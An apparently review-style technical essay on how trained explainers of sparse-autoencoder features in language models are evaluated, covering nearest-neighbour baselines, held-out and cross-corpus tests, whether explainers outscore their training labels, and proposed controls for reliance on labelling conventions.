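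A description can depend on the activation and still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder that began training with an explainer that made implausible claims. By the end of training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, accounting for 68% of their variation compared with 70%. Its descriptions therefore carried nearly as much information about the activations, but a description can carry information to another model without being true.

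## Do trained explainers work on unseen features?

Researchers usually test an explainer on features left out of its training data. A good score shows that the explainer hasn't just memorised those features' labels. But the training data contains labels for thousands of other features, some of which may be nearly identical to the test features. An explainer could score quite well by finding the closest match and repeating its label, without working out what any vector means.

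### Copying the closest label

Li and colleagues measure how far this strategy gets, using a nearest-neighbour baseline. For a new vector **v**, the baseline finds the training feature whose vector **v**ᵢ has the largest inner product with **v**, and outputs that feature's label:

output(**v**) = label of the training feature i that maximises **v**ᵢ · **v**

For vectors of equal length, the inner product is largest when they point in the same direction. Suppose a new feature responds to city names, and its inner products with three training features are 0.7 for "place names", 0.5 for "names of rivers" and 0.1 for "event handling in code". The baseline assigns it the label "place names", which has the largest inner product. It uses no language model and can only assign labels already in the corpus.

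This makes the baseline the right comparison for an explainer suspected of recycling labels. Its outputs are real labels, with the usual wording, level of detail and habitual errors, so an explainer can't beat it just by producing labels that resemble those in the corpus. The baseline also uses the vector, so it is harder to beat than using the same stock phrase for every feature.

Li and colleagues describe the baseline as a rough estimate of how well an explainer could do by memorising and interpolating. The estimate is probably too low, because the baseline copies the label of a single neighbour, while a neural network can combine many neighbours and learn which differences between vectors matter. Features with similar meanings can also have very different vectors. In an example from Meng and colleagues, their explainer described two features as "lessons learned" and "lessons", but the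 features' directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.09, so the baseline would be unlikely to find one from the other. An explainer that beats the baseline is doing more than copying the closest label, but it could still be reusing labels in a more flexible way.

### Familiar and unfamiliar vectors

Li and colleagues trained several explainers on the same labels for SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on the 1,550 features they had held out. They also gave the explainers two kinds of vector that were absent from training. Some were whole activations, which contain everything the model represents at one token of ordinary web text. Others were differences between activations, such as the activation for a sentence about Paris minus the activation for the same sentence about Rome.

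These vectors have no existing labels, so Li and colleagues used the simulation score. The quantity to predict was each vector's alignment with the model's activations. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100, and all standard errors are below one point.

| Method | SAE features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject model) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
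| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion matrix started at random | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion matrix first fitted to text | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

On SAE features, the subject model beats the better nearest-neighbour method by 11 points and Qwen beats it by 7. From this column alone, both explainers appear to read new features, with Qwen slightly worse at it.

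On whole activations, the subject model scores 49.7. Qwen scores 21.1, about half of what the baseline gets by copying labels. The columns aren't directly comparable, but Qwen's score falls on whole activations even though the baseline's rises. What Qwen learned from the labels works for SAE features but mostly fails for other vectors from the same model.

Qwen may still be reading SAE features, using a learned correspondence between directions and concepts that is more flexible than copying one neighbour but limited to the kind of vector it trained on. That may be enough for someone who only wants labels for SAE features. But the result shows that a respectable score on held-out features is poor evidence that an explainer can interpret a model's internal vectors in general.

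The subject model's own score of 49.7 is also less impressive than it looks, because an untrained copy scored 43.3. The untrained copy had an advantage, since Li and colleagues tried five strengths for each vector and kept the best description. Even so, the model could achieve most of its score without training on any labels. This is some evidence that it reads features, since the untrained copy had no labels to repeat, but it also means that the labels contributed only a modest part of this ability.

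### Privileged access or matching spaces?

Li and colleagues interpret these results as further evidence of privileged access, the idea that a model can use its own internals in ways an outside model can't.

A simpler explanation for Qwen's low score is that it receives the vectors in an unfamiliar form. The subject model's explainer already uses the space the vectors come from, while Qwen has to learn to convert them from labelled SAE features alone. Li and colleagues compared how strongly different models' activations align with the same directions across the same texts. The average correlation with the subject model was 94% for Llama-3-8B and 0.1% for Qwen. Qwen might be able to describe a whole activation if it received it in the right form.

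The 70-billion-parameter Llama model described SAE features better with a matrix fitted in advance. On whole activations, the fitted matrix also raised its score to 33.8 from 12.6, which was even lower than Qwen's. Poor conversion therefore accounts for much of the failure, at least for this model.

However, fitting the matrix this way also made the test easier, because the matrix had already trained on similar vectors. Li and colleagues fitted it on activations from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and the whole activations in the test came from FineWeb too. The activation differences came from another dataset, and on those the score rose only from 12.2 to 20.6, about the same as the untrained Llama's. Li and colleagues didn't fit a matrix in advance for Qwen, so it's unclear how much of Qwen's failure has the same cause.

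Qwen's conversion matrix may not have translated each Llama feature into Qwen's own representation of the same concept. A whole activation is roughly a sum of SAE features plus a constant offset, and a matrix that converts each feature correctly also converts their sum correctly. If the matrix had translated the features, a whole activation should have reached Qwen as a recognisable mixture, apart from the offset. The low score suggests that the matrix and the fine-tuned model instead settled on an arbitrary code that works for one feature at a time. This is only an inference, because the offset alone might have confused the explainer.

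The term "privileged access" also overstates the advantage a model has in explaining itself. Llama-3-8B, a separate model with the same architecture and very similar training, explains Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself. An explainer benefits from having nearly the same internal space as the subject model, and a closely related model can have that too.

A smaller experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the subject model supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues measured reference agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The subject model scored 43, its instruction-tuned version 57 and Llama 34. The instruction-tuned version may have done better than the subject model because instruction tuning improved its general ability at the task. Llama's lead over the better nearest-neighbour method, which scored 33, was within the margin of error, so a trained explainer doesn't always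 do better than copying labels.

A larger explainer can sometimes match the labels of a smaller model's features about as often as an explainer built from the smaller model itself. When Meng and colleagues gave their 27-billion-parameter explainer converted features from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, its descriptions matched 18.2% of the labels on the general test set, against 17.6% for the small model's own explainer, a difference well within the noise. With features from the 4-billion-parameter model, the larger explainer did worse, matching 32.8% of the labels against 37.6% for that model's own explainer.

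### Learning from few labels

The subject model's explainer also learns faster than the nearest-neighbour methods, which copy existing labels. With 0.8% of the labels, it had reached 71% of its final reference agreement, while they had reached only 55% of their own, lower, final scores. At that point, the subject model scored about 54 on the same 0–100 scale, the all-layer baseline 32 and Qwen 25. An untrained Llama scored 40.

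Qwen had been trained on about 32,000 labels by then, which is surely enough to learn how labels are worded. Its 25 points are therefore a rough upper estimate of what wording alone can get from this judge, and more than half of the subject model's 54 must come from something else. The baseline copies labels, so it improves only as the training set gains closer neighbours. The subject model's explainer improved much faster, and with 0.8% of the data it reached 93% of the baseline's full-data score. It must be using the vectors in some way that doesn't depend on a close match.

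Results from Meng and colleagues also suggest that an explainer can match few labels by imitating their wording alone. Their 1-billion-parameter explainer for a late layer matched only 5.5% of labels on the general test set after training on 48,000 pairs. Even a small model can learn the style of short labels from that many examples, so this one probably learned the style but could make little use of the vector.

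In the same experiments, the 27-billion-parameter explainer trained on 12,000 pairs matched 48.1% of labels for features from layer 16 but only 24.5% for those from layer 53. Meng and colleagues suggest that when a feature is inserted late, the model has fewer layers left to turn it into words. But each layer has its own SAE, so the late features may also be harder to describe.

### Features from another corpus

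A stricter test uses features and labels from a different source. Pepper and colleagues trained their simple adapter on three datasets and tested each version on SAE features from Llama Scope and Goodfire. The table shows the hit rate for both sets of features and the detection score for Llama Scope.

| Adapter's training data | Hit rate, Llama Scope | Hit rate, Goodfire | Detection (F1), Llama Scope |
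|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope features | 46.1% | 52.1% | 0.706 |
| Goodfire features | 47.6% | 59.2% | 0.677 |
| Wikipedia topics | 39.3% | 47.0% | 0.519 |
| None | 30.1% | 36.4% | 0.577 |

On Llama Scope features, the adapter trained on Goodfire's labels has about the same hit rate as the one trained on Llama Scope's own labels. The two sets of labels differ in style, since many of Goodfire's describe what "the assistant" is doing. Both scores depend on the feature's activations, so repeating the conventions of either set of labels wouldn't be enough to score well.

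Pepper and colleagues also trained adapters on increasing shares of the Goodfire data. The hit rates on Goodfire and Llama Scope features rose together and levelled off after about 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. If the later examples had taught the adapter only Goodfire's labelling habits, the hit rate on Llama Scope should have stopped rising before the hit rate on Goodfire did.

The Wikipedia adapter was trained without any SAE features or labels, but its hit rate was still higher than the untrained method's, by 9 points on Llama Scope and 11 on Goodfire. This improvement can't come from the conventions of SAE labels.

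But the hit rate may come partly from a different convention. The topic descriptions name specific things, and specific descriptions tend to get high hit rates. They do worse on detection, where the Wikipedia adapter scored below the untrained method. The hit rate alone therefore doesn't show that training on topics made the model better at reading SAE features.

This transfer also failed on Gemma-2-9B. The simple adapter trained on Wikipedia topics had a hit rate of 17.1% on SAE features, compared with 28.5% with no adapter and 38.9% for an adapter trained on SAE labels. A version with a low-rank matrix reached 26.1%, still below the rate with no adapter. The evidence that an explainer can learn to read SAE features without being trained on any therefore comes from Llama, and mostly from one of two scores.

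### Another dictionary for the same layer

Meng and colleagues trained their explainer on an SAE with about 262,000 features and applied it, without further training, to a separate SAE with about 65,000 features from the same layer of the same model. Agreement rose from 52.3% to 64.4% on the general test set, but fell from 80.5% to 56.5% on the features from the start of the SAE's list.

A higher score on an unfamiliar dictionary is odd. One possible reason is that a smaller SAE has broader features, which are easier to match when the judge accepts roughly correct descriptions. The two scores also come from different test features, so they don't show that the explainer reads the new dictionary better than the one it was trained on.

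Meng and colleagues conclude that the explainer's ability isn't tied to the dictionary used in training. This seems right, but a new dictionary doesn't necessarily contain new features. Both SAEs break down activations from the same layer and may well find many of the same directions. If so, copying the label of the closest feature in the larger dictionary might work quite well, and Meng and colleagues report no nearest-neighbour score. The labels for both dictionaries also come from Neuronpedia, so an explainer would score higher on reference agreement by carrying the same labelling conventions from one to the other. Pepper and colleagues provide stronger evidence in this respect because they test descriptions against activations.

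### What random splits miss

Near-copies can be a problem even when all the features come from one collection. In a model like Llama, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a direction can keep much the same meaning across several layers. The SAEs for those layers may each contain a version of the same feature. If a feature about cities from layer 16 is in the test set, its counterparts from layers 15 and 17 may be in the training set.

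The nearest-neighbour results suggest that this happens. On SAE features, searching all layers gave a reference agreement of 58.5, compared with 53.9 for searching only the feature's own layer, and a higher simulation score. The closest match must often be in another layer and have a suitable label. Pepper and colleagues' Llama Scope data carries a similar risk, because it combines two SAEs of different sizes from the same layer. None of these papers measures how common near-copies are.

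In an invented example, 60 of 100 test features have a near-copy with a correct label in the training set. An explainer that only looks up similar features describes those 60 correctly, plus 4 of the other 40 by luck. A second explainer reads the feature vectors, is equally accurate with or without a near-copy, and also gets 64 right. But on the 40 features without a near-copy, the first is right 10% of the time and the second 64%. A random split hides this difference, while keeping whole concepts out of the training set, such as every feature about geography, would expose it.

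The filter that Meng and colleagues applied to their test features also makes the results less representative. For their main SAE, at layer 16, at least 50,200 of about 262,000 features passed, or roughly a fifth. At layer 31, fewer than 26,200 passed, or at most a tenth. The 52.3% agreement on the general test set therefore applies to a minority of the dictionary. These features are probably easier to explain than the rest, since a clear pattern in the exemplars often means that the feature tracks a familiar word or concept.

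Li and colleagues didn't filter their features this way, so their test set is closer to what an explainer would face in practice. It also means that many of the reference labels are wrong, so for their data the simulation score is the better guide to whether an explainer can describe new features.

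## Can an explainer be better than its labels?

Several trained explainers outscore their own training labels on tests that use the features' activations. This is the best evidence that explainers read features rather than just repeat conventions, because a model that had learned only the labels' conventions should not describe features better than the labels do. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers choose the descriptions they score, and on whether the score would reveal a mistake that the explainer shares with its labels.

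### How large is the lead?

Li and colleagues used the simulation score to compare a trained explainer's descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels for the same held-out features of Llama-3.1-8B. The descriptions averaged 45.1 and the labels 43.3, where 100 is a perfect correlation. That lead is narrow, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Three other explainers based on Llama models also scored higher than the labels, with averages between 44.6 and 45.6, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely. But training on these labels isn't enough to beat them, since the explainer based on Qwen had the same labels and averaged only 40.6.

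Pepper and colleagues found a much larger lead with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained adapters on labelled features from Goodfire's SAE and tested them on 1,000 held-out features. Each adapter had six attempts per feature, so they also allowed six attempts for each label, either by repeating the original label or by adding five paraphrases from a language model.

| Subject model and score | Trained explainer | Existing labels | Labels plus paraphrases |
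|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, simulation score | 45.1 | 43.3 | not tested |
| Llama 70B, hit rate | 69.7% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama 70B, detection (F1) | 0.747 to 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 9B, hit rate | 38.9% | 32.6% | 39.1% |

Paraphrases raise the labels' hit rate by 10.4 points on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is over half of the adapter's lead, and they close the gap completely on Gemma. Paraphrases add no information about a feature, so part of the adapter's apparent improvement in reading features comes from having several wordings to choose from. The comparison with paraphrases is fairer, and the adapter still wins it by 9.3 points on the Llama model.

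The adapter also activates only slightly more features than the paraphrases do. For 83.2% of features, at least one of the adapter's descriptions led to a text that activated the feature, compared with 79.8% for the paraphrased labels. Most of the 9.3 points therefore probably come from activating features more reliably, and few from activating features that no version of the label could.

On detection, the adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model only tied with the labels on Llama Scope features. In a summary for general readers on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Pepper and colleagues appropriately claim only that the descriptions are "sometimes" more accurate than the training labels.

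### Lucky candidates

Trying several descriptions and keeping the best can inflate a score even when the descriptions are identical. Suppose a label has a true hit rate of 50%, and a researcher scores it on ten generated texts. By chance, the score might be 40% or 60%. If the researcher runs this test six times and keeps the highest score, that score will average about 70%.

Pepper and colleagues prevent this with two-stage scoring. After selecting a description, they discard its score and report a new one from fresh texts, so a description keeps its advantage only if it is really better and not just lucky.

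The first version of the paper reported the best of the six scores directly, giving 71% for the adapter and 63% for the labels with paraphrases. The revised figures are 1.7 points lower for the adapter, 3.0 lower for the paraphrases, and 4.8 lower for the repeated label, so the correction slightly increased the adapter's lead. This order is expected, because the scores of six copies of one label can differ only by chance.

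### Feature 41101

An average lead of nine points could come from many small improvements or a few large ones. One large improvement is on the event-handling feature, number 41101 in Goodfire's SAE for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its generic label, about completing a code snippet, has a hit rate of only 2%.

Pepper and colleagues held this feature out of training and had an adapter describe it at three strengths. All three descriptions were about event listeners or event handling, and their hit rates were 100%, 98% and 100%. Any of the three would have beaten the label easily, so selecting among them made no difference here.

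A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a description is precise, because a feature that was active on all code would also activate on texts about event listeners. The old label serves as a control, since texts about completing code almost never activate the feature. Together, the two results make it likely that the feature responds to event handling or something close to it.

Pepper and colleagues also counted extreme cases like this one. They looked for features where neither the label nor any of its paraphrases produced a hit in ten texts, while one of the explainer's descriptions produced ten hits out of ten. They found 30 among 4,541 Goodfire features (0.7%) and 87 among 3,243 Llama Scope features (2.7%). Even a gain of 100 points on each of these features would raise the average hit rate by only 0.7 and 2.7 points, so these cases explain little of the explainer's average lead. Reverse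 cases, where the label works perfectly and every description fails, would reduce that contribution further.

### Why random errors average out

Pepper and colleagues attribute the lead to random label errors averaging out, as they do in regression. The same comparison makes it possible to say exactly what averaging can't fix. Suppose that labels were numbers, and that each label missed the truth by a shared error s, the same for all similar features, plus a random error with variance σ². The average squared error of a label is then

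s² + σ²

An explainer that in effect averages the labels of n similar features, and adds reading errors of its own with variance r², has an average squared error of

s² + σ²/n + r²

The explainer is more accurate than its labels whenever r² is smaller than σ²(1 − 1/n), regardless of the shared error s. With s = 1, σ = 3, n = 9 and no reading errors, the labels have an error of 10 and the explainer has an error of 2. With s = 5, the errors are 34 and 26. The explainer's error is 8 lower in both cases, although in the second case nearly all of it is copied from the labels.

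Labels are phrases, not numbers, so this is only a model of the situation. But it shows that an explainer beats its labels when it removes more random error than it adds by misreading vectors. An explainer that couldn't read vectors wouldn't manage this, but it is easier when the labels are noisy. Li and colleagues reviewed descriptions that had no similarity to the existing label and found that faulty labels were the most common cause, so the labels were fairly easy to beat.

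Feature 41101 fits this account because only 51 of about 45,000 labelled features share its generic label, so the adapter could learn from many other features what vectors for particular kinds of code mean. If the labelling model had given that label to every code feature, the adapter would have had no better labels to learn from.

### A simulator trained on the same labels

The explainer's lead might also come from how it was tested. Li and colleagues used a simulator trained on the same Neuronpedia labels as their explainer. The simulator may therefore favour typical wording, and a trained explainer tends to write the most typical label for a feature.

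However, familiar wording can't be the main reason for the explainer's score, because the nearest-neighbour baseline and Qwen also use it and both scored below the labels. A small bonus for typical phrases could still account for some of the explainer's lead, which is only 1.8 points.

Shared errors are a more serious problem, because a simulator trained on labels and activations learns how labels are used in its training data, even when that differs from ordinary English. Suppose that in this data "place names" always belongs to features that are active on cities and never on rivers. Given this label, the simulator will learn to predict activity on "Paris" and none on "Danube". These predictions are correct, so the overly broad label gets a high score. "City names" might even score lower if the simulator had rarely seen it. Because the simulator compensates for the labelling model's systematic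 errors, the simulation score can't be used to tell whether an explainer has copied them.

A simulator that had never seen labels from this corpus would take "place names" literally and predict activity on river names too. The hit rate avoids the problem in a similar way, because the model that writes the texts was not trained on feature labels, and whether a text counts as a hit depends on the feature's actual activations.

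### Six attempts and one attempt

The results of Pepper and colleagues depend on choosing among six descriptions. Two-stage scoring removes the effect of luck on this choice but keeps its real benefit. The choice uses the feature's own activations, feedback that a label written once by a language model from exemplars never had.

The paraphrases are meant to make the comparison fair, but they only partly do. All six versions of a label mean roughly the same thing, so if the label names the wrong concept, the paraphrases do too. The adapter's six descriptions come from different strengths and can differ in content, from a broad category to a particular phrase, so there is a wider range to select from.

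The adapter that learned to write in capitals gives some idea of how single attempts perform without selection. At its best single strength, its hit rate was 42.8%, compared with 50.8% for the existing labels for the same SAE. With six attempts, it did almost as well as the ordinary adapter, so the ordinary adapter's single attempts are probably not much better. By this measure, taking one description per feature from the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore probably give worse results than using the labels. The comparison is approximate, because the capitals may have reduced accuracy slightly at a fixed strength and the two figures may come from different samples of features. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one attempt may be enough, but the published comparison allows six.

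The explainer that Li and colleagues trained doesn't have this advantage, since it writes only one description. The simulator casts doubt on its small lead, and selection casts doubt on the larger lead in hit rate. Each objection applies to only one of the results, so the results support each other to some extent.

### Specific wording

Specific descriptions also tend to get higher hit rates, whether or not they describe the feature well. Pepper and colleagues ask the model for a very short conversation that exhibits the description. If the description contains the right trigger word, the model is likely to use that word, so the description will often score well.

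For one feature from the 70-billion-parameter model, the adapter's description with the best hit rate was "My existence or presence is". Every text written to fit it activated the feature, but its detection score was zero. A judge could hardly use this sentence fragment to sort passages. Another description of the same feature, as defining someone's identity, abilities or characteristics, had a detection score of 0.71 and a hit rate of zero. This is one of the features on which the two scores differ most, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

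Fragments like this don't help a judge, so the detection results are a useful check. On the large Llama model, the adapters beat the paraphrased labels on detection by about five points on a 100-point scale, so specific wording can't explain their whole lead. The two tied on Llama Scope, so specific wording could explain much of the adapters' higher hit rates there.

However, Pepper and colleagues select one candidate description for its hit rate and, separately, one for its detection score, and the two are often different. The adapter therefore beats the labels on both measures, but for a given feature it may not produce any single description that does. The researchers present this as a strength, since different uses call for different descriptions. That is reasonable, but anyone who wants a single label per feature needs to know how one chosen description does on both tests.

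The subject model also writes the adapter's descriptions and the test texts, and judges detection. It may process its own phrasing more accurately than another model's. This can't explain a case like feature 41101, where both descriptions are plain English, but it could explain a few points on average. Using a different model to write the texts and judge the passages would show whether it does.

### An imitator can beat its labels too

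Even if an explainer's lead over its labels survived all these objections, it would not show that the explainer had stopped repeating the labels' conventions. Suppose 100 features respond only to city names. The labeller writes "place names" for 80 of them and unrelated phrases for the other 20, with no pattern that an explainer could learn. In the example from the first section, "place names" had a detection score of 0.91 for a feature like these, and an unrelated phrase would score about zero.

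| Source of the 100 descriptions | Average detection score | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller | 0.73 | 0 |
| An explainer that imitates the labeller | 0.91 | 0 |
| An explainer that reports what it reads | 1.00 | 100 |

The imitator writes the labeller's most probable phrase, "place names", for all 100 features. It gets none of them exactly right, but it scores 0.18 higher than its training labels, entirely because it drops the unrelated phrases.

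Outscoring the labels does rule out some simpler failures. If an explainer wrote stock phrases for most features, its explanations would rarely activate the right ones, and if it copied the labels exactly, including their random errors, it could only tie with them. To outscore them, it has to extract information about the feature from the vector, but its explanation may still be the labeller's usual description.

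The best adapter's selected descriptions may also repeat errors from its training labels. About 30% of the texts written to fit these descriptions don't activate the feature. Some of these failures surely occur because the adapter misread the feature, and others may come from the model that writes the texts. The rest could come from errors in the labels, but comparing the adapter's score with the labels' score can't show how many, because the same errors would lower both.

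## How can reliance on convention be measured?

An explainer can outscore its training labels and still repeat the labeller's habitual mistakes, so comparing its score with theirs doesn't measure how much it relies on convention. Seven other tests each measure part of this. Some detect when the explainer falls back on stock phrases, and others detect when it imitates the labeller. Several adapt older methods from research on probes and human annotators, and nobody appears to have published results from all seven for a feature explainer.

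### Remove the feature

The simplest test compares an explainer's normal score, S, with its score when the input carries no information about the feature, S₀. A gain of ten points means more when there were only twenty to gain, so the test divides by the room for improvement:

grounded share = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

Here S_max is the best score one could expect. The share is 0 if the vector adds nothing to the score and 1 if it raises the score to S_max. Puri and colleagues use a faithfulness score of the same form. It compares how often a model writes about a concept when researchers amplify a feature with how often it does so when they switch the feature off. If the concept appears in 10% of texts with the feature off and in 40% at the most effective amplification strength, faithfulness is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

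The result depends on what replaces the vector. A vector of zeros is easy to use but unlike anything in training, so it can produce odd descriptions. An average vector or a random direction may do the same. Another feature's vector is a normal input, but the explainer then writes a different wrong label each time, which usually scores lower than repeating the most common label. The strictest baseline is a second explainer trained without any vector, because it learns the best guess possible without one. It is safest to report the highest S₀. If the explainer normally gets six attempts per feature, the baseline should get six too.

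For reference agreement, a reasonable value for S_max is how often the labeller agrees with itself when it labels the same features twice. Using 100% instead makes the share look too low if the labels are noisy.

Published results allow a rough estimate for one explainer. If the weakest vector that Meng and colleagues tested is treated as no vector and S_max is 100%, the grounded share is (52.3 − 18.9)/(100 − 18.9), or 0.41, on their general test set and 0.65 on the features from the start of the SAE's list. Both are probably underestimates, because even the weak vector carries some information and noisy labels make a score of 100% unattainable.

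The grounded share can vary between types of question in ways that an average doesn't show. In the Llama experiments by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, LIT and the model without activations had the same average score, so the overall grounded share was zero. But when asked which sport an athlete plays, LIT scored 84% and the model without activations scored 76%, a share of 0.33. When asked which country a food comes from, LIT scored 45% and the other model scored 58%, so the share was negative. A feature explainer could likewise read features about code well but use stock phrases for everything else.

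### Shuffle the labels

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe with high accuracy may have found the property in the activations, or it may have memorised which words are nouns. To distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

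On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point.

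The method is still in use. Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 survey, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech tagging. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses a simpler version that shuffles the labels of a three-way probe. Across 13 models, accuracy falls from 69–91% to about 33%, which is chance.

A researcher would apply this to an explainer by retraining it on the same features after shuffling the labels among them. Each label stays as common as before, so the explainer can still learn how labels are worded and which ones are frequent, but not which label belongs to which kind of feature. Its score on held-out features is another estimate of S₀. With the simple adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained, this score would come close to the missing bias-only loss. The score on the training features measures how many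 arbitrary labels the explainer can memorise.

A plain shuffle is easier to pass than the original control task. A probe can do well on the control task by memorising, because most words in the test set also occur in the training set. Each feature normally appears only once, with one label, so memorising shuffled labels doesn't help an explainer with held-out features. A closer equivalent would group near-copies, such as versions of one feature from neighbouring layers, and give each group a single random label. An explainer could then match a held-out feature's label only by finding its near-copies. Subtracting the explainer's score on this test from its score on the real labels shows how much it achieves beyond looking up similar features. Unlike the nearest-neighbour baseline, this test accounts for a network that combines several neighbours.

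Researchers could also shuffle labels only within a subject, so that each feature about code gets the label of another feature about code. Any gain in score over a full shuffle then comes from recognising the subject alone. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a similarly strict control for models trained on a teacher's word choices. Besides randomising the choices, it constructs a version that keeps the frequency of every word and the difficulty of the prompts the same but changes the teacher's choice on half of the prompts.

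*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve control tasks, since it only has to return the tag that each word had in training. The grouped shuffle has the same weakness, so a high control score may reflect the number of near-copies in the data rather than the explainer's tendency to memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probed network has random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. For an explainer built from a language model, learning that a city vector means "jazz musicians" may be harder than learning that it means "city names", because the model must override what it already reads in the vector. Its control score would then be low even if it had plenty of capacity to memorise,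 which would inflate selectivity.

### Swap the descriptions

A description that reflects its feature should fit that feature better than it fits others. To test this, a researcher pairs each feature i with another feature j whose existing label is equally common, scores i's description dᵢ on both, and averages the difference:

drop = average of S(dᵢ, i) − S(dᵢ, j)

The paired features need equally common labels because rare labels are harder to match. If a researcher moves the description "technical terms" from a feature with that common label to one with a rare label, agreement falls, even if the explainer writes "technical terms" for every feature. Pairing common labels with rare ones can therefore make an explainer that ignores the features appear to read them.

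The test needs no retraining, but it is easy to pass if the two features are unrelated. "Place names" fits a city feature better than a code feature, so an explainer that recognises only the broad subject still gets a large drop. Pairing similar features makes the test harder. McCann's proposed discrimination score compares each feature with those active on the most similar sets of passages. He estimates that using eight such neighbours, with four pairs of passages for each, takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score.

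McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which takes almost no extra work. The score of "plural nouns" would then fall by a factor of 101. This correction seems too crude, because it would penalise a correct label as heavily as an overly general one if a model really does have 101 features for plural nouns.

No one seems to have run a frequency-matched swap on a feature explainer. The closest test, by Pepper and colleagues, compares each description with almost 50,000 candidate topics. Their full-rank adapter ranked the right topic first 93.7% of the time, but these were Wikipedia topics, which don't share labels the way features do.

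The same reasoning works for other kinds of explainer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the same text to three models, each trained to hint at a different secret word, and the explainer's descriptions differ. Since the text is identical, the difference has to come from the activations.

### Why these three tests miss labeller imitation

An explainer that imitates its labeller depends on the feature vector as much as one that describes features accurately. Without the vector, it cannot predict which features the labeller would have called "place names". Its score also collapses when the training labels are fully shuffled, because the shuffle leaves no labelling habits to learn. If it labels city features "place names", that description still fits them better than it fits features about code.

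Removing, shuffling and swapping all measure how strongly descriptions depend on features. An explainer that copies a labeller who always switches the labels "city names" and "river names" would score the same as a correct explainer, because its descriptions would depend on the features just as strongly.

When the score is agreement with reference labels, imitation even raises the grounded share. In the earlier example of 1,000 features, the explainer that ignores the vector matches 100 labels, the accurate one matches 900 and the imitator matches all 1,000. If S_max is 1, the grounded share is (0.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.89, for the accurate explainer and 1 for the imitator.

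Scoring by activations removes this advantage but doesn't identify the cause of a low score. The imitator would score lower on city features, but so would an explainer that had misread them. Detecting imitation requires changing the labeller or knowing independently what the features respond to.

### Hold out whole concepts

To keep near-copies of the test features out of the training set, a researcher can remove every feature about a chosen subject, such as geography, train an explainer on the rest, and test it on the removed features. The researcher then compares its score with that of a second explainer, trained on a random selection of the same size and tested on the same geography features. If the first explainer scores much lower, the second relied on labels for similar features.

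An explainer's descriptions can also show whether it relies on convention. If an explainer trained without geography labels describes city features with the most common phrases from other subjects, it is relying on convention. If it writes "names of cities", it must have read this from the vector, since it had no such label to copy.

This test can also give some evidence of imitation. An explainer can't learn a labeller's habit of calling cities "place names" without seeing any labels for cities. If removing the geography labels from training makes the descriptions of city features score higher on activations, the explainer was probably learning a mistake from those labels. If the score falls, the result is weak evidence either way, because the explainer may have learned both useful knowledge and a bad habit from them.

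The main difficulty is deciding which features belong to a concept. Sorting features by the passages that activate them is safer than sorting them by their labels, which would leave a mislabeled city feature, for example, in the training set.

Existing tests hold out kinds of data instead of concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluates its explainers on tasks that differ from their training, including ones where the answer doesn't appear in the input text. Pepper and colleagues took adapters trained on one corpus and tested them on another. A simple adapter trained on SAE labels for Gemma ranked the right Wikipedia topic first only 3.2% of the time, but placed it in the top 100 for 46.5% of topics. But changing the corpus changes the vectors, labels and concepts together, so this kind of test can't show which of them an explainer depends on.

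### Compare two labellers

Imitation of a labeller is easier to see when two labellers have different habits. The test is to train two otherwise identical explainers on the same features, one with labeller A's labels and the other with labeller B's, and have both describe new features. Differences between their descriptions of the same feature must come from the labels or from chance.

The basic idea comes from research on human annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used BERT, a language model from 2018, to study three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowd workers. When they added the worker's identity to the input, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on one dataset and from 82.9% to 84.5% on another. On the third it rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be chance. BERT could also often identify who had written an example,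 with an F1 between 0.76 and 0.91 for each of the five most productive workers on one dataset.

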